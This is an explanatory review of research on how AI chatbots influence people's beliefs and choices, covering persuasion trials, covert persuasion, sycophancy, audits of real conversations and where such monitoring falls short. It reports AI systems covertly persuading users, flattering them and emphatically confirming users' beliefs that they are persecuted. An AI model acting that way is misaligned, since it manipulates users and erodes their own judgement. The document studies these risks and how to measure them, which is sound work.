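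Nearly 20% of those who initially supported Trump supported him less afterwards. People at one end of a scale can move in only one direction, so random changes in their answers could produce some of this shift. But random changes should also have moved Biden's supporters towards Trump, and they showed no significant change. The result is therefore hard to dismiss as noise, although Potter and colleagues could not identify which feature of the conversations caused it.

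By contrast, a later experiment found that models had no detectable effect on people's attitudes when they weren't instructed to persuade. In *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) had voters discuss a policy issue with a model that was either instructed to argue one side or left to converse naturally. Across all conversations, people moved 3.5 percentage points towards the model's measured position on the issue, but the instructed models accounted for this shift. They shifted attitudes by over 10 points more than the uninstructed models did. The confidence interval for the uninstructed models excluded the smallest effect the researchers had preregistered as meaningful.

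The 3.5 points are an average across two very different groups, so they are not a good measure of the influence of ordinary chatbots. The result is also evidence that a model with a measurable political leaning does not necessarily pass it on to its users.

These experiments used different models and outcomes, so both results may be correct. People may also have more to learn about a strike in 1919, or a candidate's lesser-known policies, than about a policy issue they have argued over for years.

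Slant can also differ by subject and by source. In *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias* (2026), neutral articles about abortion received left-leaning summaries in 10% of cases and right-leaning ones in 4%. Neutral articles from right-leaning outlets received right-leaning summaries in 9% of cases and left-leaning ones in 1%. Aldahoul and colleagues allowed for differences between subjects by measuring movement towards each model's own position on the issue under discussion.

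### Personal advice

*People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) describes another trial from the UK AI Security Institute, with 2,302 participants in the UK. Most spent 20 minutes discussing their health, career or relationships with GPT-4o, while a comparison group talked to it about hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of those who had sought personal advice reported following it, compared with 59.5% in the hobby group.

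The chatbot also gave advice to the hobby group, so the gap of 16 percentage points shows that people were more likely to report following advice about a personal problem than advice about a hobby. It does not show how many would have done the same things without the chatbot. Someone who already planned to see a doctor counts as having followed GPT-4o's advice if it told them to see one.

To measure the effect on choices, researchers need an outcome that means the same thing in both groups. They could ask all participants if they saw a doctor, whether or not the chatbot suggested it, and check appointments instead of relying on memory. The researchers acknowledge that some participants may have misremembered or given the answer they thought was expected.

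The advice brought no lasting gain in well-being over a chat about hobbies, and people felt slightly worse right after discussing a personal problem. Over 60% of people reported acting on the advice they received, even when an AI judge rated it as high-stakes.

The chatbot differed slightly from a default assistant. The researchers prompted it to give advice, adding extra safety instructions in some conditions, and a filter replaced any reply that looked harmful. The filter replaced few replies, since only 0.09% contained potentially harmful advice. But this figure comes from single conversations with a general sample of the public, so we can infer little from it about people in a crisis.

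### Writing assistants

An assistant may also influence people while helping them write. In Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues' *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), 1,506 people wrote a short post on whether social media is good for society. Some wrote alone, and others received suggestions from GPT-3, which they could accept word by word. The experimenters used hidden prompts to slant the suggestions toward a chosen side, and 86% of the complete sentences GPT-3 suggested supported that side.

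In a survey afterwards, 45% of those who had received suggestions favourable to social media said it was good for society, compared with 35% of those who wrote alone. Opinions shifted by 0.22 standard deviations with the favourable assistant and 0.19 with the critical one. Most participants thought the suggestions were balanced. Only 30% of people whose view the assistant contradicted noticed the imbalance.

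*AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) reports on a larger 2026 study, which ran two experiments with 2,582 people. The experimenters again built in a slant. In the experiment on standardised testing, opinions moved by nearly half a point on a five-point scale. Suggestions that appeared as people typed had a stronger effect than reading a list of the same AI's arguments before writing. Opinions shifted even among the roughly 30% of participants who accepted no suggestions.

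Both studies show what a one-sided writing assistant can do, but not that ordinary assistants are so one-sided. Even an assistant with no built-in slant can distort what people write. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026), people wrote essays on whether money leads to happiness, and those who relied heavily on a language model were 68.9% more likely to take a neutral position than those with no access to one. The writers may still have kept their own opinions, so a trial should ask people what they think as well as analyse what they wrote.

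### Telling learning from manipulation

Suppose the woman talks to an assistant and decides not to invest. She may have learned that most of the restaurant's profit comes from one yearly festival, or the assistant may have frightened her with an invented failure rate. The trial records the same change of mind in both cases. Researchers can use several tests to tell these cases apart, though each has gaps.

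Testing whether beliefs moved towards the evidence requires some statements known to be true and others known to be false. If belief in the true statements rises by 0.6 points and belief in the false ones by 0.5, people have mostly become more willing to agree. If belief in the false statements falls instead, they have probably learned something.

In a second UK trial, with 1,711 people, Luettgau and colleagues told GPT-4o either to support the user's existing beliefs or to argue for a randomly chosen side. Neither instruction changed the average effect on belief in true and false statements. This doesn't rule out manipulation, because a chatbot that argues for the truth half the time and against it the other half could change many people's beliefs without changing that average.

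The test also can't settle questions of value or emphasis. In the experiment on historical events, the slanted accounts changed people's opinions even though all the accounts were factually accurate.

To test whether people stand by a change in their views once they know how the assistant behaved, researchers can tell a random half of the participants after the survey that the assistant gave arguments for only one side, and then ask everyone again. If those who were told go back to their old view, they probably would not have accepted the influence had they understood it.

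If participants don't return to their earlier views, the result is harder to interpret. In the 2026 study of writing assistants, neither a warning beforehand nor an explanation afterwards reduced the shift. Participants may have found the arguments good, or they may not have noticed the influence. Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, called it "the subtlest of manipulations" in the Science News article *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. People can't easily discount an influence they don't believe they felt. Warnings may work better against open argument. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) tested them on people who then talked to a model that was trying to change their views. A stronger version of the test would also supply the arguments the assistant left out, since people can't judge an omission without knowing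 what was missing.

**Does the assistant give the same information to people with opposite views?** Suppose the woman's brother opposes the investment and asks the same assistant about it. If it tells her about the restaurant's loyal customers and tells him about its debts, each may become more confident in their original view without hearing anything false. If it told them both about the customers and the debts, their views should move closer together. Researchers can compare what the assistant tells each side, and they can report changes in belief separately for people who started on each side.

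An assistant can pass this test and still be biased. The models in Potter and colleagues' experiment leaned towards Biden whoever they were talking to, so they were not just telling people what they wanted to hear. But they may have given everyone the same one-sided picture.

It also helps to vary the quality of the reasons the assistant gives. *Tailored to you* (2026) describes an experiment by Landes and colleagues in which people rarely adopted an AI's moral advice when it came with bad justifications. People who respond to the quality of the reasons are using their judgement, at least in part. If good and bad reasons worked equally well, something else about the assistant would have to explain its influence.

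The default GPT-4o accounts of history show how the tests can be used together. The text was accurate, which rules out falsehood, and every reader in that group got the same version, which rules out flattery. That leaves emphasis as the remaining explanation for the shift in their opinions. Researchers could test this by also giving those readers the Wikipedia account and checking whether their opinions move back.

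### How many people a trial needs

The rule that a two-group trial needs about 16/d² people per group is a rounded form of

n = 2(1.96 + 0.84)² / d² ≈ 15.7 / d²,

where 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and 0.84 from the 80% chance of detecting an effect of d standard deviations. An effect of 0.3 takes about 175 people per group, and an effect of 0.05 takes about 6,300. Because a default assistant exerts influence in only some conversations, its average effect may well be nearer to 0.05, or 1.25 points on a 100-point scale with a standard deviation of 25.

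If the groups were equal, Shu and colleagues had about 480 people in each, enough to reliably detect an effect of 0.18. If the true effect of the default account is 0.14, a trial of this size would detect it only about 58% of the time. Statistically significant results from trials with such low power tend to overstate the effect, so a replication may well find a smaller one.

A study needs fewer participants if it asks for their views beforehand. If the answers before and after have a correlation of 0.8, adjusting for the earlier answer cuts the number needed by 64%, from 6,300 per group to about 2,300. This works less well for actions such as investing, which people can't report in advance.

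A study needs even more participants when some don't stick to their assigned source. If only 70% of the assistant group use the assistant, and 10% of the comparison group use it anyway, the difference between the groups shrinks to 60% of the assistant's effect. Detecting an effect of 0.05 without using participants' earlier answers would then take about 17,400 people per group.

Showing that an assistant has no meaningful effect is slightly harder than detecting one. Under the usual standard for equivalence, researchers need about 6,900 people per group to have an 80% chance of ruling out effects larger than 0.05 in either direction when the true effect is zero.

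Samples this large are affordable when the task is short. Jakesch and colleagues paid participants $15 an hour. At that rate, paying 12,600 people for a 20-minute task would cost about $63,000. Following them for months to find out what they did with their savings would cost far more, and some would drop out.

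## Estimating how much influence reaches people in ordinary use

A trial measures how an assistant affects the people who consult it, but a regulator may want to know how much it influences everyone who uses it. That also depends on exposure, meaning how often, if ever, a person encounters the influencing content. For example, a chatbot's persuasive arguments against a tax have no effect on someone who only asks it for recipes.

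### Receiving a message and accepting it

Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, divide political persuasion into two steps, following the political scientist John Zaller. A voter has to receive a message before they can accept or reject it, so

share of voters persuaded = share who receive the message × share of those who accept it.

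Experiments that pay people to talk to a chatbot about politics make the first share nearly 1. In the earlier formula s × r × e, s × r corresponds to receiving and e to accepting.

The team measured acceptance by comparing chatbots with videos. In their first experiment, with 5,198 people, a conversation with Claude 3.5 Sonnet raised support for benefits for undocumented immigrants by 0.36 points on a five-point scale, and a three-minute video of a teacher raised it by 0.35. Five weeks later, the effects were 0.21 and 0.20. In a second experiment on three issues, the chatbot was no more persuasive than 30- to 60-second campaign advertisements.

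They then added the cost of reaching people and estimated that a campaign would pay between $48 and $74 for each voter it persuaded by chatbot, compared with $100 by traditional methods. But they thought traditional methods were much easier to scale up, because campaigns have no ready way to get large numbers of voters to talk to a chatbot.

These estimates are based on models from late 2024 and early 2025. Three of the same researchers later found newer chatbots more persuasive than a campaign video, which would lower the cost per persuaded voter. For example, if it costs $5 to bring a voter into a conversation, raising the success rate from one in ten to one in five would cut that cost from $50 to $25. More persuasive chatbots still wouldn't reach voters who never start a conversation.

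A company that runs a popular assistant already has an audience, but if it wanted to influence users' views on a particular topic, it would find that they mostly want to talk about other things.

### Eight weeks with a covert persuader

In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla tested how much such a company could achieve. They built a chatbot service with web search, voice and image features, and invited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota to use it. Participants could import their preferences from an assistant they already used. For four weeks, participants did small paid tasks, such as planning a trip, to get used to the service.

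The researchers then randomly assigned 3,160 of them to three groups. For eight weeks, 1,422 people used a chatbot secretly instructed to argue against their existing view of universal basic income, a regular cash payment to everyone. The other 1,738 used the same chatbot without those instructions. At the end, 632 of the 1,738 had one conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view, and everyone else chatted about autumn. All participants earned $4 for each of the eight weeks in which they had at least ten conversations.

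The secret instructions were mild. When a conversation already touched on jobs, money, taxes or similar subjects, the chatbot was to add one or two sentences for or against basic income, at most once per conversation. If a mention didn't fit, it was to leave basic income out. A second model deleted closing paragraphs in which the mention seemed forced.

| | Eight weeks of covert persuasion | One overt conversation |
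|---|---|---|
| Effect on views, in standard deviations (95% interval) | 0.034 (0.00 to 0.07) | 0.36 (0.31 to 0.41) |
| Shift in support for $1,500 a month, in percentage points | 1 (−1.6 to 3.7) | 21 (16.9 to 24.9) |
| Typical number of words in sentences naming basic income, per conversation | 54 | 212 |
| Rated as trying to persuade, in standard deviations above control | 0.13 | 1.55 |
| Rated as biased, in standard deviations above control | 0.12 | 1.28 |

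The covert effect is statistically significant only on the researchers' preregistered one-sided test. They also asked one question about basic income in weekly surveys, and detected no effect in any week and no clear sign that the effect grew. The study therefore provides little evidence that small influences add up over two months.

Exposure was lower than the researchers had expected. After five weeks, only a third of the covert group had seen the chatbot mention basic income. The researchers then added an economic news story and suggested conversation topics to the service for all groups. By the end, 60% of the covert group had seen at least one mention. The chatbot raised the subject in about 3.4% of the group's conversations.

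A rate per conversation can be a poor guide to the number of people reached. The covert group had about 65 conversations each. If the mentions had fallen on conversations at random, the share of people who saw at least one would have been

1 − (1 − 0.034)^65 ≈ 89%.

The actual figure is much lower than 60% because the mentions were unevenly spread across users. Some people talk about money and work far more than others, and some use chatbots more. An auditor who has only a rate per conversation therefore can't work out how many users are affected.

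The covert group was slightly more suspicious of the chatbot and slightly less willing to recommend it or keep using it. Velez and colleagues conclude that a company trying this could lose customers. But the group sent about as many messages as the others during the eight weeks and reported similar trust, so the evidence for that conclusion comes from what people said they would do.

Arguing harder would probably lose more of users' goodwill. The researchers had a model answer the covert group's opening messages again under the overt instruction. They then scored both sets of replies with another model that predicts users' preferences. The covert reply scored higher in 67% of pairs.

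### Splitting the tenfold gap

The overt conversation had about ten times the effect of the covert campaign (0.358/0.034 = 10.5). Part of the gap comes from people who never met the argument. Among those who answered the final survey, assignment to the covert group raised the share who had at least one conversation in which the chatbot argued its assigned side by 51 percentage points. This is a stricter measure than the 60%, which counts any mention. Dividing the average effect by this share gives the effect among the people reached:

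0.034 / 0.51 ≈ 0.067,

or 0.068 before rounding. The calculation assumes that the secret instructions had no effect on people unless the chatbot argued its side.

Exposure therefore accounts for a factor of about 2. Even if the chatbot had argued its side to everyone at the same strength, the covert campaign would have had only about a fifth of the overt conversation's effect (0.068/0.36).

Some of the remaining gap may be due to elapsed time. The overt group answered the questions straight after the conversation, whereas someone in the covert group might have last seen the argument weeks before. The researchers looked separately at the 24% of respondents who'd had an opening for the subject in the 24 hours before the survey. In this subgroup, the estimated effect among those reached was 0.14, about twice the overall figure. If elapsed time accounts for all of that difference, it explains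 a factor of 2 and leaves a factor of about 2.6. But the researchers did not randomly assign who had a recent opening, and they chose this analysis after seeing the results. A decline of this size is at least plausible, since 57% of the chatbot's effect in the earlier immigration experiment remained after five weeks.

The covert messages were also shorter, at 54 words each compared with 212 in the overt conversation. Their length may matter less than how the text was broken up. People who saw the assigned argument did so in an average of 2.7 conversations, for a total of roughly 150 words over the eight weeks. Those words came as asides in conversations about other things, with little chance for the chatbot to answer objections.

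More frequent persuasive asides might not have had a larger effect on people's views. The researchers replayed each participant's earlier conversations to predict how often the subject would come up. The third of participants with the highest predictions had 2.4 times as many persuasive conversations as the third with the lowest, but the effect on their views was no larger.

In an earlier test on the same service, researchers paid people to discuss social media with a chatbot that had secret instructions either to defend social media or to give a balanced account. Attitudes differed between the two groups by 0.17 standard deviations while the instructions were in force, by 0.10 three weeks later and by 0.03 after nine weeks. So when a whole conversation is about the subject, covert persuasion can work better than it did in the main experiment. The two results are only loosely comparable,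 because people may hold stronger or weaker views on social media than on basic income.

All these factors are uncertain because the covert effect is small. If the true effect were 0.069, the top of its interval, the total gap would be about fivefold instead of tenfold. If it were close to zero, the ratio would not be meaningful, and neither would splitting it into factors.

### How far the result extends

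Velez and colleagues list reasons their study could overstate or understate influence in ordinary use. They chose an issue on which opinions should be easy to move, paid people to use the chatbot and added features that encouraged talk about the economy. These choices should have made persuasion easier than in ordinary use. But a determined company could write bolder instructions, train the model to be more persuasive or give it slanted sources. Participants had also used the chatbot for only about four weeks, and the consent form had told them they might see persuasive information.

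The sample was also unrepresentative of voters in general. The researchers emailed 4.97 million voters and enrolled 4,423, fewer than one in a thousand, and those who took part were more Democratic and more interested in politics. The researchers cancelled a second survey planned for four weeks later because the effect was so small. They therefore can't say how long either effect lasted.

The researchers attribute much of the weak exposure to a shortage of natural openings, but the mild instructions also contributed. A classifier found that in about 18 conversations per person, or 28% of the total, something the user wrote could have led the chatbot to bring up basic income. The chatbot did so in 11% of those conversations. Many of the openings may have been poor, but a company willing to let its chatbot sound less natural could have used more of them.

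The researchers told the experiment's chatbot to raise basic income, so the 3.4% does not measure how often an ordinary assistant promotes a policy of its own accord. The 0.034 is also not an upper limit on the effect an ordinary assistant can have. If somebody asked about basic income, an assistant with a slant could express that slant throughout its answer, whereas the experimental chatbot had only a sentence or two.

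### Flattery has more openings

A chatbot that promotes basic income discreetly has to wait until the user mentions money or work. Sycophancy doesn't depend on a particular topic, so a chatbot has many more opportunities for it.

Suppose half of an assistant's conversations give it a chance to flatter the user, and it does so in a tenth of those. Then 5% of conversations contain flattery, which is more than the 3.4% that contained the covert message. If flattery were spread randomly across conversations, 96% of users would encounter it at least once in 65 conversations. The share would be lower if flattery were concentrated among people who often ask for advice, as the mentions of basic income were concentrated in the experiment.

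Flattery also differs from the covert chatbot's persuasion because it agrees with views people already hold, while the chatbot argued against them. A small effect from the chatbot therefore gives little reason to expect a small effect from flattery. To estimate flattery's total influence, researchers would still need to know how often it occurs in real conversations and how it affects people there, and no published study reports both.

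### Counting openings in real conversations

The companies that run assistants can count openings for influence directly, because they store the conversations. Anthropic does this with a tool called Anthropic Insights, formerly Clio. A researcher writes a question, such as what type of guidance the person wants, and Claude answers it for every conversation in the sample. The tool groups the answers into categories and reports the percentage of conversations in each. The researchers don't read the conversations.

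Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) applied the tool to 250,000 US conversations on Claude.ai from one week in September. The right-hand column converts its percentages into numbers of conversations.

| Kind of conversation | Share | Number out of 250,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Touches on politics, public policy or social issues | 5.75% | 14,375 |
| Concerns elections or voting | 0.51% | 1,275 |
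| Asks whom or what to vote for | 0.01% | 25 |
| Violates Anthropic's election rules | 0.002% | 5 |

The last two figures are less certain than the first two. EconoTimes' *Claude Will Add State-Based Voting Answers and Official Results* (2026) reports that 0.01% is the upper end of Anthropic's 95% interval, so the tool may have found only about 15 requests for voting advice. If Claude wrongly put one conversation in 10,000 into this category, it would report 25 such requests in a sample that contained none.

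Velez and colleagues cite the September figures as evidence that opportunities for political persuasion are rare, but their frequency varies from week to week. Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026), published a week after their paper, reports that on Election Day about 10% of US conversations touched on politics and more than 5% concerned elections or voting. The share for elections was ten times September's. A directory entry for Anthropic's *Elections and AI in 2024* gives a smaller rise for the previous election, from under 0.5% of use overall to just over 1% in the weeks before the vote.

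Most people wanted information, such as how to register, but those asking about judicial races and ballot measures were much more likely to ask Claude to help them weigh the options or decide. Voters often know little about these contests, so a slanted answer might matter more there than in a presidential race. An average over all political conversations would not show this difference.

These percentages describe what users ask about. In the formula, they give s for political influence but not r, because they don't show whether Claude's answers favoured anyone.

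### Counting what the assistant does

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used the same tool to study 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations, this time including the assistant's replies. They looked for what they call situational disempowerment, which a person experiences to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgements aren't really their own, or their actions don't fit their values. For example, someone who wants to save a forest might ask an assistant to write a letter to the council, then send it even though it doesn't express their position.

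A transcript rarely shows what a person values or what they do next, so the researchers mainly measured the potential for disempowerment. They rated each conversation for signs that it could distort the user's picture of reality, or that the user was handing over moral judgements or personal decisions and actions to the AI.

The most common severe problem was the potential to distort reality, which occurred in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. Rates were much higher in conversations about relationships and lifestyle. Among the worst examples, the AI told users that their beliefs about being persecuted were "CONFIRMED", and wrote complete romantic messages that people apparently sent word for word. Some users later regretted sending them.

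This study's rate of less than 0.1% is not directly comparable with the results of sycophancy tests, in which models endorse the user about half the time. The tests use only conversations that invite endorsement, and they count mild cases. The study's rate is a share of all conversations, including requests for computer code, and it counts only severe cases. Praise for a poor restaurant plan would probably not count as severe, although it could cost the woman her savings.

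The figure isn't a rate of manipulation either, because it includes influence that users asked for. Someone who repeatedly asks "what should I say" has requested the script. The persecution cases come closer to spontaneous manipulation, because those users appear to have stated a belief that Claude then emphatically endorsed. To estimate spontaneous influence, the researchers would have to separate what users asked for from what Claude added.

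Among conversations with user feedback, those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. A company that looked for harmful influence in its users' complaints would therefore miss much of it.

Such conversations became more common in the same feedback data between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues don't know why. The kind of people who leave feedback may have changed, or users may have come to trust AI more.

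### What outsiders cannot check

Researchers outside Anthropic can't repeat either analysis, because they don't have the conversations. In spring 2026, the company let three outside groups, at Stanford, Oxford and the evaluation organisation METR, use its tool to study about 250,000 conversations each. The groups chose their own questions and could publish results that Anthropic disliked, but they too saw only categories and percentages.

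This makes mistakes hard to find. Anthropic says that the results are sensitive to how a researcher words a question, and that a badly worded question can put conversations into categories that misrepresent them. Its staff deal with this by revising their questions over several weeks. The outside groups tested theirs on WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, which they could read directly. WildChat has more casual and creative use than Claude's conversations do, and some questions that worked well on it produced misleading categories when applied to Claude's.

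One of these groups could use the tool to estimate how often Claude uses guilt. But it couldn't have people label a random sample of the same replies to measure how often the tool is wrong, so it couldn't correct the estimate for judge error.

Very rare behaviour may also drop out of the results because, to protect privacy, Anthropic requires each published pattern to cover a sufficient variety of users and inputs. If a few people in crisis each received a different kind of dangerous reply, those replies might never form a category. Also for privacy reasons, Sharma and colleagues could analyse only single transcripts, so they would have missed influence that builds up over months across a user's separate conversations.

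Outsiders can check for covert persuasion without a company's help. Velez and colleagues point out that such persuasion has to appear in what a chatbot writes, so an auditor who regularly sends the same prompts could notice when the answers become more political. However, the audit cannot show how many users ask questions that elicit the more political answers.

### When an audit finds nothing

An auditor may read thousands of conversations and find no manipulation at all. The true rate could still be above zero. If it is p, and the conversations are a random sample, the chance of finding no cases in n conversations is

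(1 − p)^n.

The upper 95% limit is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%. Setting the expression equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives approximately

p = −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n.

If the rate were higher than this, the auditor would have had a more than 95% chance of finding at least one case. The table applies the rule to an assistant with 1.2 billion weekly users who have one conversation each.

| Conversations audited, with no cases found | Upper limit on the rate | Upper limit on cases per week |
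|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3.6 million |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 360,000 |
| 250,000 | 0.0012% | 14,400 |
| 1.5 million | 0.0002% | 2,400 |

An audit of 10,000 conversations that finds no manipulation is compatible with anywhere from zero to 360,000 manipulative conversations a week, so the 360,000 should not be quoted as an estimate.

The rule assumes that the auditor recognises every case. If an AI judge detects only 80% of cases and raises no false alarms, the limit becomes 3/(0.8n), or 450,000 conversations a week. If it detects only 20%, the limit is 1.8 million.

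An auditor can get a tighter limit by sampling only the conversations where the behaviour is most likely. Suppose 5% of conversations are requests for personal advice, and the behaviour occurs only in those. A random sample of 10,000 conversations would include about 500 such requests, so finding no cases would give a limit of 3/500, or 0.6% of requests for advice. Finding no cases in 10,000 requests for advice would lower the limit to 0.03%. If there are 60 million such requests a week, this reduces the maximum from 360,000 cases to 18,000. The lower limit doesn't account for any cases in the kinds of conversation the auditor left out.

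### Forecasting rare behaviour

An audit that finds no failures can still show how close the assistant came to one. A model can answer the same request differently each time, so Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, define a request's elicitation probability as the chance that a new reply to it shows the behaviour in question. If 1% of replies to a request contain an appeal to guilt, an auditor who reads a single reply will probably see nothing wrong, while one who generates 500 replies will probably see about five such appeals.

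Most requests have very low elicitation probabilities, and much of the risk comes from the few with the highest. Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability exceeded by only one request in n. The researchers found that ln(−ln Q(n)) falls roughly in a straight line as ln n rises. They fitted the line to the ten highest probabilities in a small test and extended it to larger numbers of requests.

In other words, −ln Q shrinks by the same proportion each time n grows tenfold. Suppose an auditor tests 1,000 requests about purchases and finds that one request in 100 produces guilt at least 0.1% of the time, and one in 1,000 does so at least 1% of the time. −ln Q is then 6.9 and 4.6, a fall of one third. Two more falls of one third give 3.1 and 2.0, so the auditor would forecast that one request in 10,000 will produce guilt at least 4.6% of the time, and one in 100,000 at least 13% of the time. This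 forecast gives the auditor a reason to look for those requests, which the auditor has not yet seen.

Jones and colleagues tested the method mainly on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 requests to forecast the risk among 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. They also forecast how often models with different system prompts, such as prompts for sales or medical work, would choose power-seeking answers to multiple-choice questions. They didn't test guilt, flattery or any other form of influence.

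The method suits rare and serious failures, such as a model confirming a frightened person's belief that their neighbours are poisoning them. It adds little for ordinary flattery, which an auditor can count directly. It is also expensive, since the auditor may need hundreds of replies to each request.

The researchers tested forecasts up to about a thousand times the size of the original sample, but forecasts for the largest assistants would have to go much further. Going from 10,000 audited conversations to 1.2 billion is a factor of 120,000. They think the trend would still hold, but checking it at that scale would cost too much.

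These estimates also assume that later requests resemble the ones in the test. A developer can make this more likely by drawing the test from recent conversations, but people's requests change. About one in 200 of Claude's US conversations were about elections in late September, and more than one in 20 were by Election Day, so a test drawn in September would have included too few of them to represent use on Election Day.
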